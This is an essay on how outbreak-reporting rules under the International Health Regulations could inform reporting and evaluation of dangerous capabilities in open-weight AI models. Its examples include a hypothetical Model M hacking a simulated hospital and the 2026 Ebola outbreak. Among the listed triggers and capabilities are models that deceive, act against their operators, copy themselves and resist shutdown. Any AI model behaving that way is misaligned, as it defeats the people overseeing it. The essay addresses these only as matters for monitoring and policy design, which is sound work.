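Gomez and colleagues object to current laws mainly because the organisation that sees a danger often cannot see the resulting harm. A developer may notice that its chatbot has helped somebody with a weapon, but any attack would happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. If developers must report only confirmed harm, they need not report anything while there is still time to act. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore recommend working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident.

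Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The second condition is stricter than the standard in the IHR, which require a report when an event "may constitute" an emergency. It would also be hard to meet for a new hacking ability, because a test can show what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to use that ability.

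Gomez and colleagues write that the theft of weights counts under SB 53 only if it results in death, injury or property damage, but the section they cite, 1107, belongs to California's Labor Code and protects whistleblowers. The duty to report uses a separate definition in the Business and Professions Code, which mentions only death or bodily injury. If thieves used stolen weights to destroy a company's records, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading. The duty is therefore narrower than Gomez and colleagues thought, which strengthens their argument.

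Gomez and colleagues also present 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as the threshold in California's law. Those figures define a catastrophic risk, but a single death or injury is enough when it results from stolen weights or loss of control. Gomez and colleagues are right that deception is California's only trigger that requires no harm, but other AI rules have such triggers too. New York has copied the deception trigger, and the EU's Code appears to cover the theft of weights without further harm.

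### What happens to these triggers once the weights are public

The theft of a closed model's weights is a sensible reason for a warning, because someone outside the company then has the model and can remove its safeguards. Theft is not a useful trigger once the developer has published the weights, since anyone can download them. Likewise, under the EU's Code, a signatory's commitment to protect a model's weights ends when it makes them available for download.

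Loss of developer control does not work well as a trigger either. Every developer that publishes weights gives up control of the copies, so a literal reading would require escalation for every open model. A narrower trigger would apply only when a model acts against the people running it. That is a useful alarm, but it depends on somebody noticing an event, and it would miss the invented Model M, which did what the university asked.

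Help with weapons is just as dangerous when it comes from an open model, but the developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies. Gomez and colleagues apply their triggers to dangers that developers observe in real use. For an open model, testing may be the only way to find the danger before an attack, so the trigger has to be the discovery of the capability.

The eight criteria, applied as written, would probably discard the invented Model M, because no event has occurred that AI could have caused and a simulated attack is not a narrow escape. The result would be the same even if the model had succeeded in all ten runs.

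Reporting rules must also cover hazards found by people outside the developer. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers are best placed to see hazards but have the least incentive to report them. When a model's weights are open, however, a university, a security firm or a criminal may find a hazard first. Requiring outside researchers to report could discourage them from testing. A more promising rule would require developers to pass on credible findings they receive, and would give researchers a protected way to report directly to a government.

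### An illustrative Annex 2 for AI

An AI version of Annex 2 could combine a short list with a test, as the original does. The version below is only an illustration, and no government has adopted it. A government would always report credible evidence that a model with public weights can do any of the following:

- give people without specialist training enough practical help to make a weapon capable of killing many people;
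- break into a well-protected network without human help while defenders try to stop it;
- copy itself to other computers and keep running despite attempts to shut it down.

These resemble the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but here a test result is enough.

Each item would need a precise test, including the number of runs. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average, a test with ten runs will show no success about 35% of the time. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point about legal thresholds that nobody can check in practice. They contrast these with the EU's rules for financial firms, which use measurable limits such as disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

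The list would also need frequent revision. Smallpox can remain on the IHR list for decades because every new case would still be extraordinary. An AI capability that is extraordinary in one open model may soon be common in others. An annual review could remove a capability once many public models have it and governments have acted on the warning.

For everything else, officials would answer four questions.

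| Question | Officials answer yes if, for example |
|---|---|
| Could the capability cause serious harm? | it could endanger lives or disrupt an essential service, even if it has appeared only in a simulation |
| Does the model add much to the tools already available? | earlier public models, ordinary software and published instructions do not offer the same ability at a similar cost |
| Can other people easily repeat the result? | the method needs little money, equipment or expertise |
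| Are likely targets in other countries unprepared? | the vulnerable systems are common, or repairing them would take longer than copying the method |

A government would notify others if at least three answers were yes, including the second. The IHR require only two, but that would be too few here because many open models can give hackers some help and are easy to use. If older models are just as good at helping hackers, another warning gives defenders nothing new to do.

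The difficult part of the second question is choosing what to compare the model with. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, such as a textbook. The risk from information that is otherwise available only from a rival chatbot is therefore still included. The security rules in the EU's Code do compare the model with other AI models, and exempt it if it is less capable than one already available for download.

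When deciding whether a new model warrants a warning, officials should consider what other public models can do, because attackers can use those too. But they should compare the new model with the level of ability that governments were last warned about, not only with the model before it. Otherwise, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single release triggering a warning.

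### The invented Model M under the illustrative test

Suppose the simulated hospital network had no active defenders, as in the British and American test of Kimi K3. The invented Model M would then not meet the second item on the list, and officials would turn to the questions. The answer to the first is yes, because an attack on a hospital could endanger patients. The answer to the third is also yes if the university's fine-tuning was cheap and simple. The fourth is probably yes too, unless hospitals abroad are much better protected than the simulated one.

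The decision therefore depends on what the model adds. The university has compared its fine-tuned version only with the developer's earlier result for Model M, so the comparison doesn't show what other open models can do. It could fine-tune the best older open model in the same way and run the same attack. If that model failed all ten times, officials could provisionally answer yes and notify other governments. Three successes against none is weak evidence, but officials would be claiming only that the model may be dangerous.

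If the older model also succeeded three times, Model M would add little. The university would instead have found a training method that makes several public models more dangerous. Officials should then apply the questions to the method and name every model it is known to work on, because a warning about Model M alone would leave defenders unaware of the others. Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion, which groups incidents with a shared cause, is useful here.

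If the university could not run the comparison, officials would have too little information to answer yes or no, and a confidential consultation would be the better choice.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose developers publish 100 models a year, four of them hazardous, and the test flags 90% of the hazardous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

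On average, the test would flag 3.6 of the four hazardous models and 9.6 of the 96 harmless ones, so about 27% of its roughly 13 alarms would be true. If its errors were independent, the test would also have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one hazardous model that year.

These numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, so it helps to see which of them matter most.

| Assumptions | Alarms a year | True alarms | Share that are true |
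|---|---|---|---|
| 100 releases, 4 hazardous, 90% sensitivity and specificity | 13.2 | 3.6 | 27% |
| The same, with 99% sensitivity | 13.6 | 4.0 | 29% |
| The same, with 99% specificity | 4.6 | 3.6 | 79% |
| 400 releases, still 4 hazardous, 90% for both | 43.2 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 100 releases, 4 hazardous, with the accuracy measured for Annex 2 | 63.3 | 3.8 | 6% |

Clearing harmless models more reliably helps far more than catching a few more hazardous ones, because most models are harmless. The last row uses the sensitivity and specificity that Edelstein and colleagues measured for Annex 2. About a third of the alarms in their study were true, but about a quarter of the events they examined mattered internationally. With only 4% of models hazardous, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce a much smaller share of true alarms.

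The number of releases may also grow. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of that part of the EU's Code cite estimates that hundreds of models may exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years. They had written the rules with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind. If most of the additional models are harmless, they will add false alarms without adding true ones. A preliminary filter could exclude models that are clearly weaker than those already available, if it also accounts for what fine-tuning might add.

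Whether 13 alarms a year are acceptable depends on what people do when they receive one. In the first example there are about 2.7 false alarms for every true one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if the average benefit of a true alarm is more than 2.7 times the average harm from a false one. With 400 releases, the benefit would have to be 11 times the harm.

A confidential report to another government could meet either standard. A few specialists might spend several days on a false alarm, but a correct warning might give hospitals time to repair their networks before an attack. A small national team could handle thirteen such reports a year, and a low threshold makes sense at this stage.

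Governments should want stronger evidence before issuing a public alert that would lead hospitals to disconnect their systems than before contacting each other. A false alarm could delay treatment and unfairly damage the developer's reputation, and attackers could learn from even a true one which model to download. Nine or ten unnecessary shutdowns a year would probably also make hospitals slower to respond to the next warning.

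Independently repeating each test could provide some of that evidence. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, about four alarms a year would remain, and three would be true. But more hazards would be missed, since only 81% of the dangerous models would fail both tests. The improvement also depends on unrelated errors, and two laboratories that use the same unrealistic simulation are likely to make the same mistake.

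## How are hazards noticed before anyone officially reports them?

Health agencies use both indicator-based and event-based surveillance to look for outbreaks. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics and laboratories send in routine counts, such as the number of measles cases each week. These counts are easy to compare from week to week, but they cover only the illnesses listed on the reporting form. Event-based surveillance scans news and rumours, so it can pick up a local newspaper's report of a cluster of deaths before anybody knows the cause.

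A country can count cases of known diseases and also watch for unusual events, which is called event-based surveillance. Thailand has a system for each and a third for laboratory results, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026). For AI, journalists and volunteers already provide something like event-based surveillance, but nobody has routine counts of what people do with downloaded models.

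### Turning counts into alarms

Suppose that clinics in one district report 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5 cases of severe diarrhoea on seven successive days. The mean is 5, and the sample standard deviation, which measures how much the counts vary, is 1.29. A simple rule raises an alarm when a count is at least three standard deviations above the mean. The threshold here is 8.87, so nine cases on the eighth day would raise an alarm.

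Seven days are too few to show how much the counts normally vary, and this week may just have been a steady one, so even a threshold of three standard deviations can be too low. If cases occur independently at an average of five a day, nine or more will occur by chance on about 7% of days, and a ministry watching 100 such districts would get about seven false alarms a day. The true standard deviation is 2.24. Using it would raise the threshold to 12 cases and reduce the false alarms to about one every two days.

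The higher threshold delays the alarm. Suppose an outbreak adds one case on its first day, then two, four and eight. With the usual five cases, the daily totals are 6, 7, 9 and 13, so the alarm comes on the third day with the lower threshold and on the fourth with the higher one. Whether the extra day matters depends on how fast the disease spreads and how much work each false alarm causes. Neither threshold can detect a disease that the clinics do not count.

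### One news story on its way through the WHO

The WHO's main tool for event-based surveillance is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a web-based system it developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and shares with national health agencies. According to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*, EIOS collects material from around 15,000 public sources in near real time. Software sorts the articles into more than 600 categories, such as diseases and health measures, and identifies the places they mention. Users then filter them by topic, place, language or source. A new version with more AI came out in autumn 2025, and the WHO says the system supports more than 110 countries.

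*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with an imaginary outbreak. An analyst at WHO headquarters finds a news article about unexpected deaths in the north of a country, where people have fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst suspects cholera, looks for other reports and compares the numbers with past outbreaks. Cholera is unusual in that province, and the share of patients who die is high even for cholera. After discussing the report with the WHO's cholera specialists, the analyst passes it to the WHO's country office. If the evidence had been weaker, the analyst could have discarded the report or watched for further news for up to a week or two.

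The next day the country office confirms the story with the health ministry, and the National IHR Focal Point notifies the WHO. Staff make an initial assessment that addresses the same issues as the four questions in Annex 2, and they repeat it whenever new information arrives. Because the outbreak is spreading and unusually deadly, they spend another two or three days assessing in more detail the danger to health, the risk of spread and the chance that the country cannot control the outbreak.

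In this example, the WHO takes three or four days to go from a news article to a full assessment. Hamblion and colleagues work for the WHO and invented the example, so it shows how the process should go rather than how long it usually takes.

Besides EIOS, the WHO receives alerts by email and shares a warning system for animal diseases with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Outside the WHO, ProMED, run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, has circulated outbreak reports since 1994. Its specialist moderators select reports from readers and the media and add comments. ProMED ran short of money in 2023 and announced a plan to charge subscribers, and some moderators stopped work in protest.

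### The cost of reading more

A wider search finds a little more but takes much more work. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured this at Germany's Robert Koch Institute over two weeks in July 2023. The officer on duty read EIOS articles from 56 chosen sources, along with some restricted sources such as the EU's early-warning system. The team reported 20 signals relevant to Germany, 16 of which it had found through EIOS.

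A comparison set of more than 1,000 sources was slightly faster and more complete, but it contained 35,546 articles instead of 1,138. Over ten working days, the officer would have had to screen about 3,550 articles a day instead of 114. The study reports this as a 35-fold increase, but its totals give a 31-fold increase. Even if the larger set had caught all four signals that came from elsewhere, the officer would have had to screen about 8,600 extra articles for each one. The test took place before the new version of EIOS, which may have reduced the work.

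South Korea's disease agency searched more widely. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency identified 425 events in 99,945 media articles from June to October 2023. The agency found eight of these events an average of 20 days before the WHO listed them. Its real lead was probably shorter, because the WHO checks events before listing them and may have already known about some of these for days.

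Few alerts may turn out to matter. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan recorded 414,057 alerts after August 2023. Officials verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, about one for every 46,000 alerts. A system with that ratio can work only if its staff can dismiss nearly every alert quickly and with little effort.

### What the WHO may do with an unofficial report

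Article 5 of the IHR requires the WHO to collect information about events through its own surveillance. Article 9 allows it to use reports from newspapers, doctors, charities and other sources besides governments' notifications and consultations.

The WHO must assess such a report by "established epidemiological principles" and inform the country where the event is supposedly happening. Before acting on the report, it must also consult that country and try to obtain verification. The WHO text requires only an attempt at verification, so a government cannot block action simply by failing to reply.

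The WHO must also make the information available to the countries bound by the IHR, and it may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". It can therefore withhold the name of a doctor who reports an outbreak against her government's wishes, but she has no guarantee that it will.

Governments have a modest incentive to report an outbreak before a newspaper does, because the limits on how the WHO shares information with other governments apply to notifications and consultations but not to unofficial reports. The WHO must still consult the country before it passes on an unofficial report.

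Article 9 also requires countries to report dangers abroad within 24 hours, but only "as far as practicable" and only when infected people, contaminated goods or carriers such as insects have crossed a border. A health ministry that merely reads about an outbreak in a neighbouring country therefore has no duty to report it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) does not list Article 9 among the changes, so the 2024 amendments left these limits in place.

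An agreement on AI could borrow the rule on unofficial reports almost unchanged. In the invented Model M case, an international body could start work as soon as it read the university's results, without waiting for a report from the developer's government. The rule on dangers abroad would need a different test, because a model file can reach another country without an infected traveller or a contaminated crate. The test could be evidence that people in other countries can download the model, rather than an imported case. Since the source may be an employee of the developer, the agreement should probably keep sources confidential unless there is a good reason to name them.

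### How often health systems are fast enough

The 7-1-7 target gives health systems seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven days to complete the early response. The response consists of up to seven actions, including an investigation, a laboratory diagnosis and advice to the public. Resolve to Save Lives, the health organisation that developed the target, claims in *The 7-1-7 target* that one in four countries use it or are preparing to.

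The target is only slightly stricter than past practice. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the target's designers drew on a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in which detection took a median of eight days and notification took a median of three.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Later figures cover Thailand (Watakulsin and colleagues), Liberia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*) and Cambodia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*).

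| Place and period | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Cambodia, January 2023 to July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

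These rows do not show that countries have become faster. The five countries chose which events to include, partly according to the data they had, whereas Thailand tried to include every eligible event but had complete dates for only 827. Cambodia's yearly detection figures add up to 29 events on time, not the 36 in its total, so the true share may be 50%. All the figures leave out outbreaks nobody noticed, which makes detection look better than it is.

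Frightening diseases seem to attract attention sooner. In the study of five countries, 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa met all three targets, compared with none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know about the disease or suspect it. Training the people who see the first patients might solve that problem, but scanning more news would not.

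A seven-day limit on detection would be hard to apply to AI. Health officials date the emergence of a new disease from the first patient's symptoms, which they can often establish later, but a capability has no such date. The university found the invented Model M's hacking ability ten weeks after release, though the ability may have been obtainable from the first day, or only after somebody published a better fine-tuning method. The limits on notification and response would be easier to copy, since both start from a recorded event.

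### Applying outbreak methods to AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents have many of the weaknesses of outbreak reports. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and draws mostly on media coverage, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The count may rise because AI has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate these explanations. They divide the history of a type of harm into six phases:

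1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents continue at a steady, high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
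6. Rare and mitigated: controls work well and incidents are few and mild.

A type of harm can also move backwards, for example when a safeguard stops working.

Before assigning a phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the incident counts in three ways. They estimate how many recent incidents have not yet reached the database. If only half of incidents are usually recorded within three months, ten recorded incidents from three months ago suggest that about twenty happened. They also divide incidents by a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. If incidents double while distance quadruples, the rate per mile has halved. Finally, where media attention may distort the counts, they use Google search trends to estimate and remove its effect.

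Self-driving vehicles provided a way to check the results, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to report the distance driven each year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the database with the official collision reports for the period from January 2019. The mean reporting delay in the database was 170 days. A few very late entries probably account for much of that mean, since the delay model the researchers fitted implies a median of about 17 days.

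The database was a poor guide to the collisions. The correlation between the monthly numbers was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the researchers applied the same automatic rules to both records, they got the same phase in 15% of months, and chance alone would produce about 10%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.062. The database contained no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies had reported at least one collision in each of those months.

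Some of this mismatch was predictable. Companies must report collisions that no journalist would write about, and the database also includes Teslas driving under human supervision and incidents outside California. The result still matters for AI, because a government without mandatory reports would have only the database.

Abraham and colleagues therefore want specialists to decide the phase, using the statistics as evidence. They demonstrate this with the same vehicle incidents. After excluding Teslas, they saw that the remaining risk was concentrated in California and read the reports to learn when companies had started or stopped operating there. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by 2022, and Cruise's departure after an accident in October 2023. The automatic rules used only the numbers, so they could not distinguish the arrival of a new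 company from cars becoming more dangerous.

The study gives stronger evidence that the automatic rules performed poorly than that the experts performed well. The researchers checked the rules against an outside record, but they made the expert judgement themselves, and no independent panel repeated it. They also acknowledge that their judgement revealed changes in where companies operated, not in how safe the vehicles were.

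The study's other case, deepfakes, is closer to open-weight models because the tools circulate as files that anyone can copy. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how often people use the tools, so the researchers counted the stars, or public bookmarks, that eight popular tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months.

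After these adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023, so the adjustments may have revealed the change about a year earlier. The result was the same when the researchers reduced the weight of old stars more quickly. However, all versions of the analysis depend on the same stars, which show interest in a tool but don't establish that anyone used it.

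### What could governments watch once the weights are public?

Using an AI model on a private machine leaves no central record. Sick people often go to a clinic, where a doctor can record their illness, but a criminal who finds a model useful has strong reasons to hide it. Governments would have to rely on indirect signs and their own tests.

**Modified versions** are the easiest to observe, because people publish many of them on the same platforms as the original. A version whose creator advertises that it no longer refuses requests, or has had extra training in hacking, is an obvious one to test. The counting rule for disease reports could also help. Suppose users upload 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5 new versions of the invented Model M on the seven days of a week, then nine the next day. An analyst could then check whether somebody has found a powerful new training method or many people just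 want the model in another language. But the count would miss any version that its creator keeps private, as a careful university might.

Download counts could give a rough idea of exposure and help officials choose which models to test first, but they are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems can inflate the count by downloading the same file thousands of times. The count also misses people who get a copy from someone at their company or from another site, so a low count is weak evidence that a model is safe to ignore.

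**Misuse reports** are the closest equivalent to hospital cases. For an open model, they have to come from victims, the police or security firms. They arrive only after somebody has misused the model or tried to, and an investigator may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. As with the vehicle incidents, misuse could have occurred even if the database is empty.

Of these methods, only **repeated evaluations** can directly reveal a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it. Testers who do one round of ten runs have about a 35% chance of missing an ability that works one time in ten. Three rounds would cut that to about 4%. Later rounds can also use tools and training methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Testers could run rounds on a schedule and add one when a new method appears or a closed model shows a new ability.

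Nobody can test every version of every model so often. The public signs could help testers choose which ones to test, much as EIOS helps an analyst choose which articles to investigate. The case for expert judgement is strong here because a rise in uploads or downloads has many harmless explanations. But experts can also cause delays, as Focal Points do when they wait for several offices to approve a notification. A sensible compromise would be to let a count automatically trigger a closer look, with a deadline, and have people decide whether to warn others.

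How testers prepare a model may matter more than how often they test it. Suppose a government laboratory had run the hospital simulation on the invented Model M every four weeks after its release. It would have had two chances to find the problem before the university did in week ten. If the laboratory had fine-tuned the model as the university did, and the true success rate was 30%, a round of ten runs would have had only about a 3% chance of missing the ability. But if the ability appears only after fine-tuning, no number of runs on the original weights would have found it.

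## How is a report checked, and who decides that it is an emergency?

Under the International Health Regulations, the government of the affected country checks a report, and the WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is an international emergency. For an AI model with public weights, any laboratory with enough computing power could check a report of a dangerous capability, but no international official has the authority to declare an emergency.

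### Twenty-four hours to answer

When the WHO learns from a newspaper, a doctor or another unofficial source about a possible international emergency, Article 10 requires it to tell the government concerned which reports it has received and ask for verification. Within 24 hours, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and send whatever public-health information it has. It must also provide the kind of detail that accompanies a formal notification, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths, but Article 10 sets no separate deadline for this.

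A government can meet the 24-hour limit without establishing whether the report is true. If its officials have not yet visited the affected town, they can acknowledge the request and truthfully reply that they know very little. The WHO text also defines verification more narrowly than a scientist would, as information from a country confirming the status of an event on its own territory. A government with something to hide would therefore be checking itself, and Article 10 gives the WHO no right to send inspectors or collect samples. Governments still disagree about how fully China answered the WHO's requests in early 2020.

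When the WHO receives information about a possible emergency, it must also offer to help the government assess how far the disease could spread, whether it could disrupt travel and trade, and whether the control measures are adequate. The offer may include international support for an on-site investigation, but the government can decline.

If the government declines the WHO's offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. It must take the government's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said "may" instead of "should". The change makes it harder for the WHO to justify staying silent, but the WHO still has no firm duty to share the information. Article 10 sets no deadline for accepting the offer, so the WHO has to judge when a slow answer has become a refusal.

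### Who can declare an emergency

The IHR define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

Under Article 12, the Director-General decides, but must first consult the governments of the affected countries. If the Director-General and those governments agree that the event is an emergency, the Director-General asks a group of experts, the Emergency Committee, what to recommend to governments. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General then decides. An affected government can therefore argue against a declaration and delay it a little, but cannot veto it.

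The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts to suit the event, and at least one member should be nominated by an affected country. Affected countries can present their case to the committee but cannot ask it to postpone the meeting. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, information from the affected countries, the Annex 2 test, the scientific evidence, and the risk that the event will harm health, spread internationally or disrupt international traffic.

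The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Only a communicable disease can qualify, and it must meet four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
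- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. A chemical leak can be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency. Many of the IHR's provisions on assistance and recommendations use the same wording for both levels, so the higher level is mainly a stronger signal.

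### An Ebola outbreak and a test for the wrong virus

These rules were applied in 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks, and no vaccine or treatment had been approved for it.

Congolese officials began to suspect Ebola in mid-April, after a series of deaths, and sent samples to the laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of Congo's national biomedical research institute, says in WUWF's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) that the first tests were done on 30 April. They were negative, as were more tests a couple of weeks later.

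The first known patient, a health worker, developed symptoms on 24 or 25 April; the WHO (2026) gives both dates. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri where four health workers had died within four days. A rapid-response team investigated there and in the Rwampara health zone on 13 May. The Bunia laboratory tested 20 samples from Rwampara with a standard Ebola test, and all were negative. Officials also sent samples to the national institute in Kinshasa, which used a broader test and confirmed an Ebola virus in eight of them on 15 May. Genetic sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo, and the government declared an outbreak the same day.

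The standard test runs on a machine called GeneXpert and detects only the common Ebola virus. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the machine accepts only its manufacturer's own test kits, none of which could detect Bundibugyo. The laboratory in Bunia therefore could not switch to another kit. But Bundibugyo had already caused outbreaks in Uganda in 2007 and Congo in 2012, and laboratory tests for it existed.

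The staff could have identified the illness sooner if they had doubted the negative results. Reuters (2026) reports that they were investigating an illness that looked like Ebola, but initially failed to send samples for further testing after ruling out the common virus. Health workers had also mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

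A second test also corrected a false positive. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) originally included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, in a person who had returned from Ituri, which made it appear that the virus had reached the capital. When the national institute repeated the test, the result was negative, and WHO withdrew the case on 17 May.

### How much of the delay was the test's fault?

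The WHO at first described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gave, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. On 20 May its officials moved the start of the outbreak back, telling reporters that the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months, judging by the number of cases.

Later investigations suggested that the outbreak had started even earlier. *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection* (Tasamba, 2026) describes a report in *Science* for which researchers interviewed about 100 people around Mongbwalu, including relatives of victims, coffin makers and cemetery guards. The researchers looked for households in which at least two people had died within 21 days with symptoms that fitted Ebola. They found more than 500 suspected cases between mid-January and 15 May, and concluded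 that the outbreak had begun in January or earlier. On 10 August the WHO's regional director for Africa put the start in February, based on genetic sequencing.

Investigators who interview people months later cannot reliably distinguish Ebola from other causes of fever and bleeding, so some of the 500 may have had something else. Sequencing can miss early infections if none of the sampled viruses descend from them. In September, allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) still described the date as debated.

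If the interviews are right, the wrong test caused only a small part of the delay. The *Science* report traces one chain of infection to a woman who died on 25 January, 110 days before the confirmation. The first negative test came on 30 April, so the failed tests account for at most 15 of those days. During the other 95 days, a better machine in Bunia would have helped only if somebody had suspected Ebola and taken a sample.

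Those last 15 days probably did a lot of harm, however, because the outbreak was already large. WHO officials quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) suspected that a single event on 5 May, possibly a funeral, had infected many people. By 10 August Congo had confirmed 4,200 cases, and more than 1,900 people had died.

### Declaring an emergency before the committee met

Uganda confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May. Both patients had travelled from Congo and had no apparent link to each other. After consulting the two countries' health ministers, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC. WHO pages differ on whether he did so on 16 or 17 May, but in remarks published by the WHO (2026), Tedros said it was early on Sunday, the 17th. It was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. The committee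 met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

The WHO's account of the outbreak already includes the emergency declaration but still lists following up with the Congolese and Ugandan Focal Points on the official notification among the organization's continuing tasks. The rules allowed this because Article 12 lets the Director-General decide based on the information the WHO has received and does not require a formal notification.

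Acting before the committee met is harder to reconcile with the text, because Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice and it had not yet given any. But when the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, a paragraph of the same article has the committee advise on recommendations, not on whether the emergency exists. The WHO's statement cites that paragraph, which is a reasonable basis for acting before the committee had advised.

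Tedros gave reasons for each part of the definition. The outbreak was extraordinary because there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many more people were infected. The cases in Kampala showed that the disease had spread internationally, and the countries needed help to determine the outbreak's size. Uncertainty about its size therefore counted in favour of a declaration, although laboratories had confirmed only ten cases in the two countries.

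In June 2019, by contrast, the WHO declined to declare a PHEIC for an Ebola outbreak in the same part of Congo that had lasted ten months, killed more than 1,300 people and just reached Uganda. allAfrica reported that the committee advised against a PHEIC for the third time and that Tedros accepted its advice. The acting chair said that there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical charity Wellcome, thought that a declaration would have been justified because it would have brought more money and political support. Tedros declared a PHEIC the following month, after the committee's fourth meeting.

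The slow step was different in 2026 and 2019. In 2026, laboratories took ten days from the alert to identify the virus, and the declaration followed within two more days. In 2019, the virus had already been identified, and the delay came from a dispute about whether a declaration would help, which better tests would not have settled.

According to RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026), the committee held its third meeting on the 2026 outbreak on 17 November, and Tedros confirmed on 25 November that the outbreak still met the conditions for a PHEIC. The WHO (2026) then updated its recommendations to governments.

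### How an AI evaluation can give a false negative

The test in Bunia worked as designed, but the patients had a different virus. An AI evaluation can fail in the same way if it uses short hacking puzzles to test whether a model can carry out a long attack, or covers only the original weights when the danger comes from fine-tuning.

Weak elicitation, such as giving the model too few tokens or accepting its refusals, is more like running the right test on a poor sample from the patient.

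The laboratory in Kinshasa could test for a whole family of viruses at once and then identify the species. Nobody has a comparable test for dangerous AI capabilities in general. A negative evaluation is therefore evidence against only the abilities it measured, under the conditions the testers used, and a developer should publish those conditions with the result.

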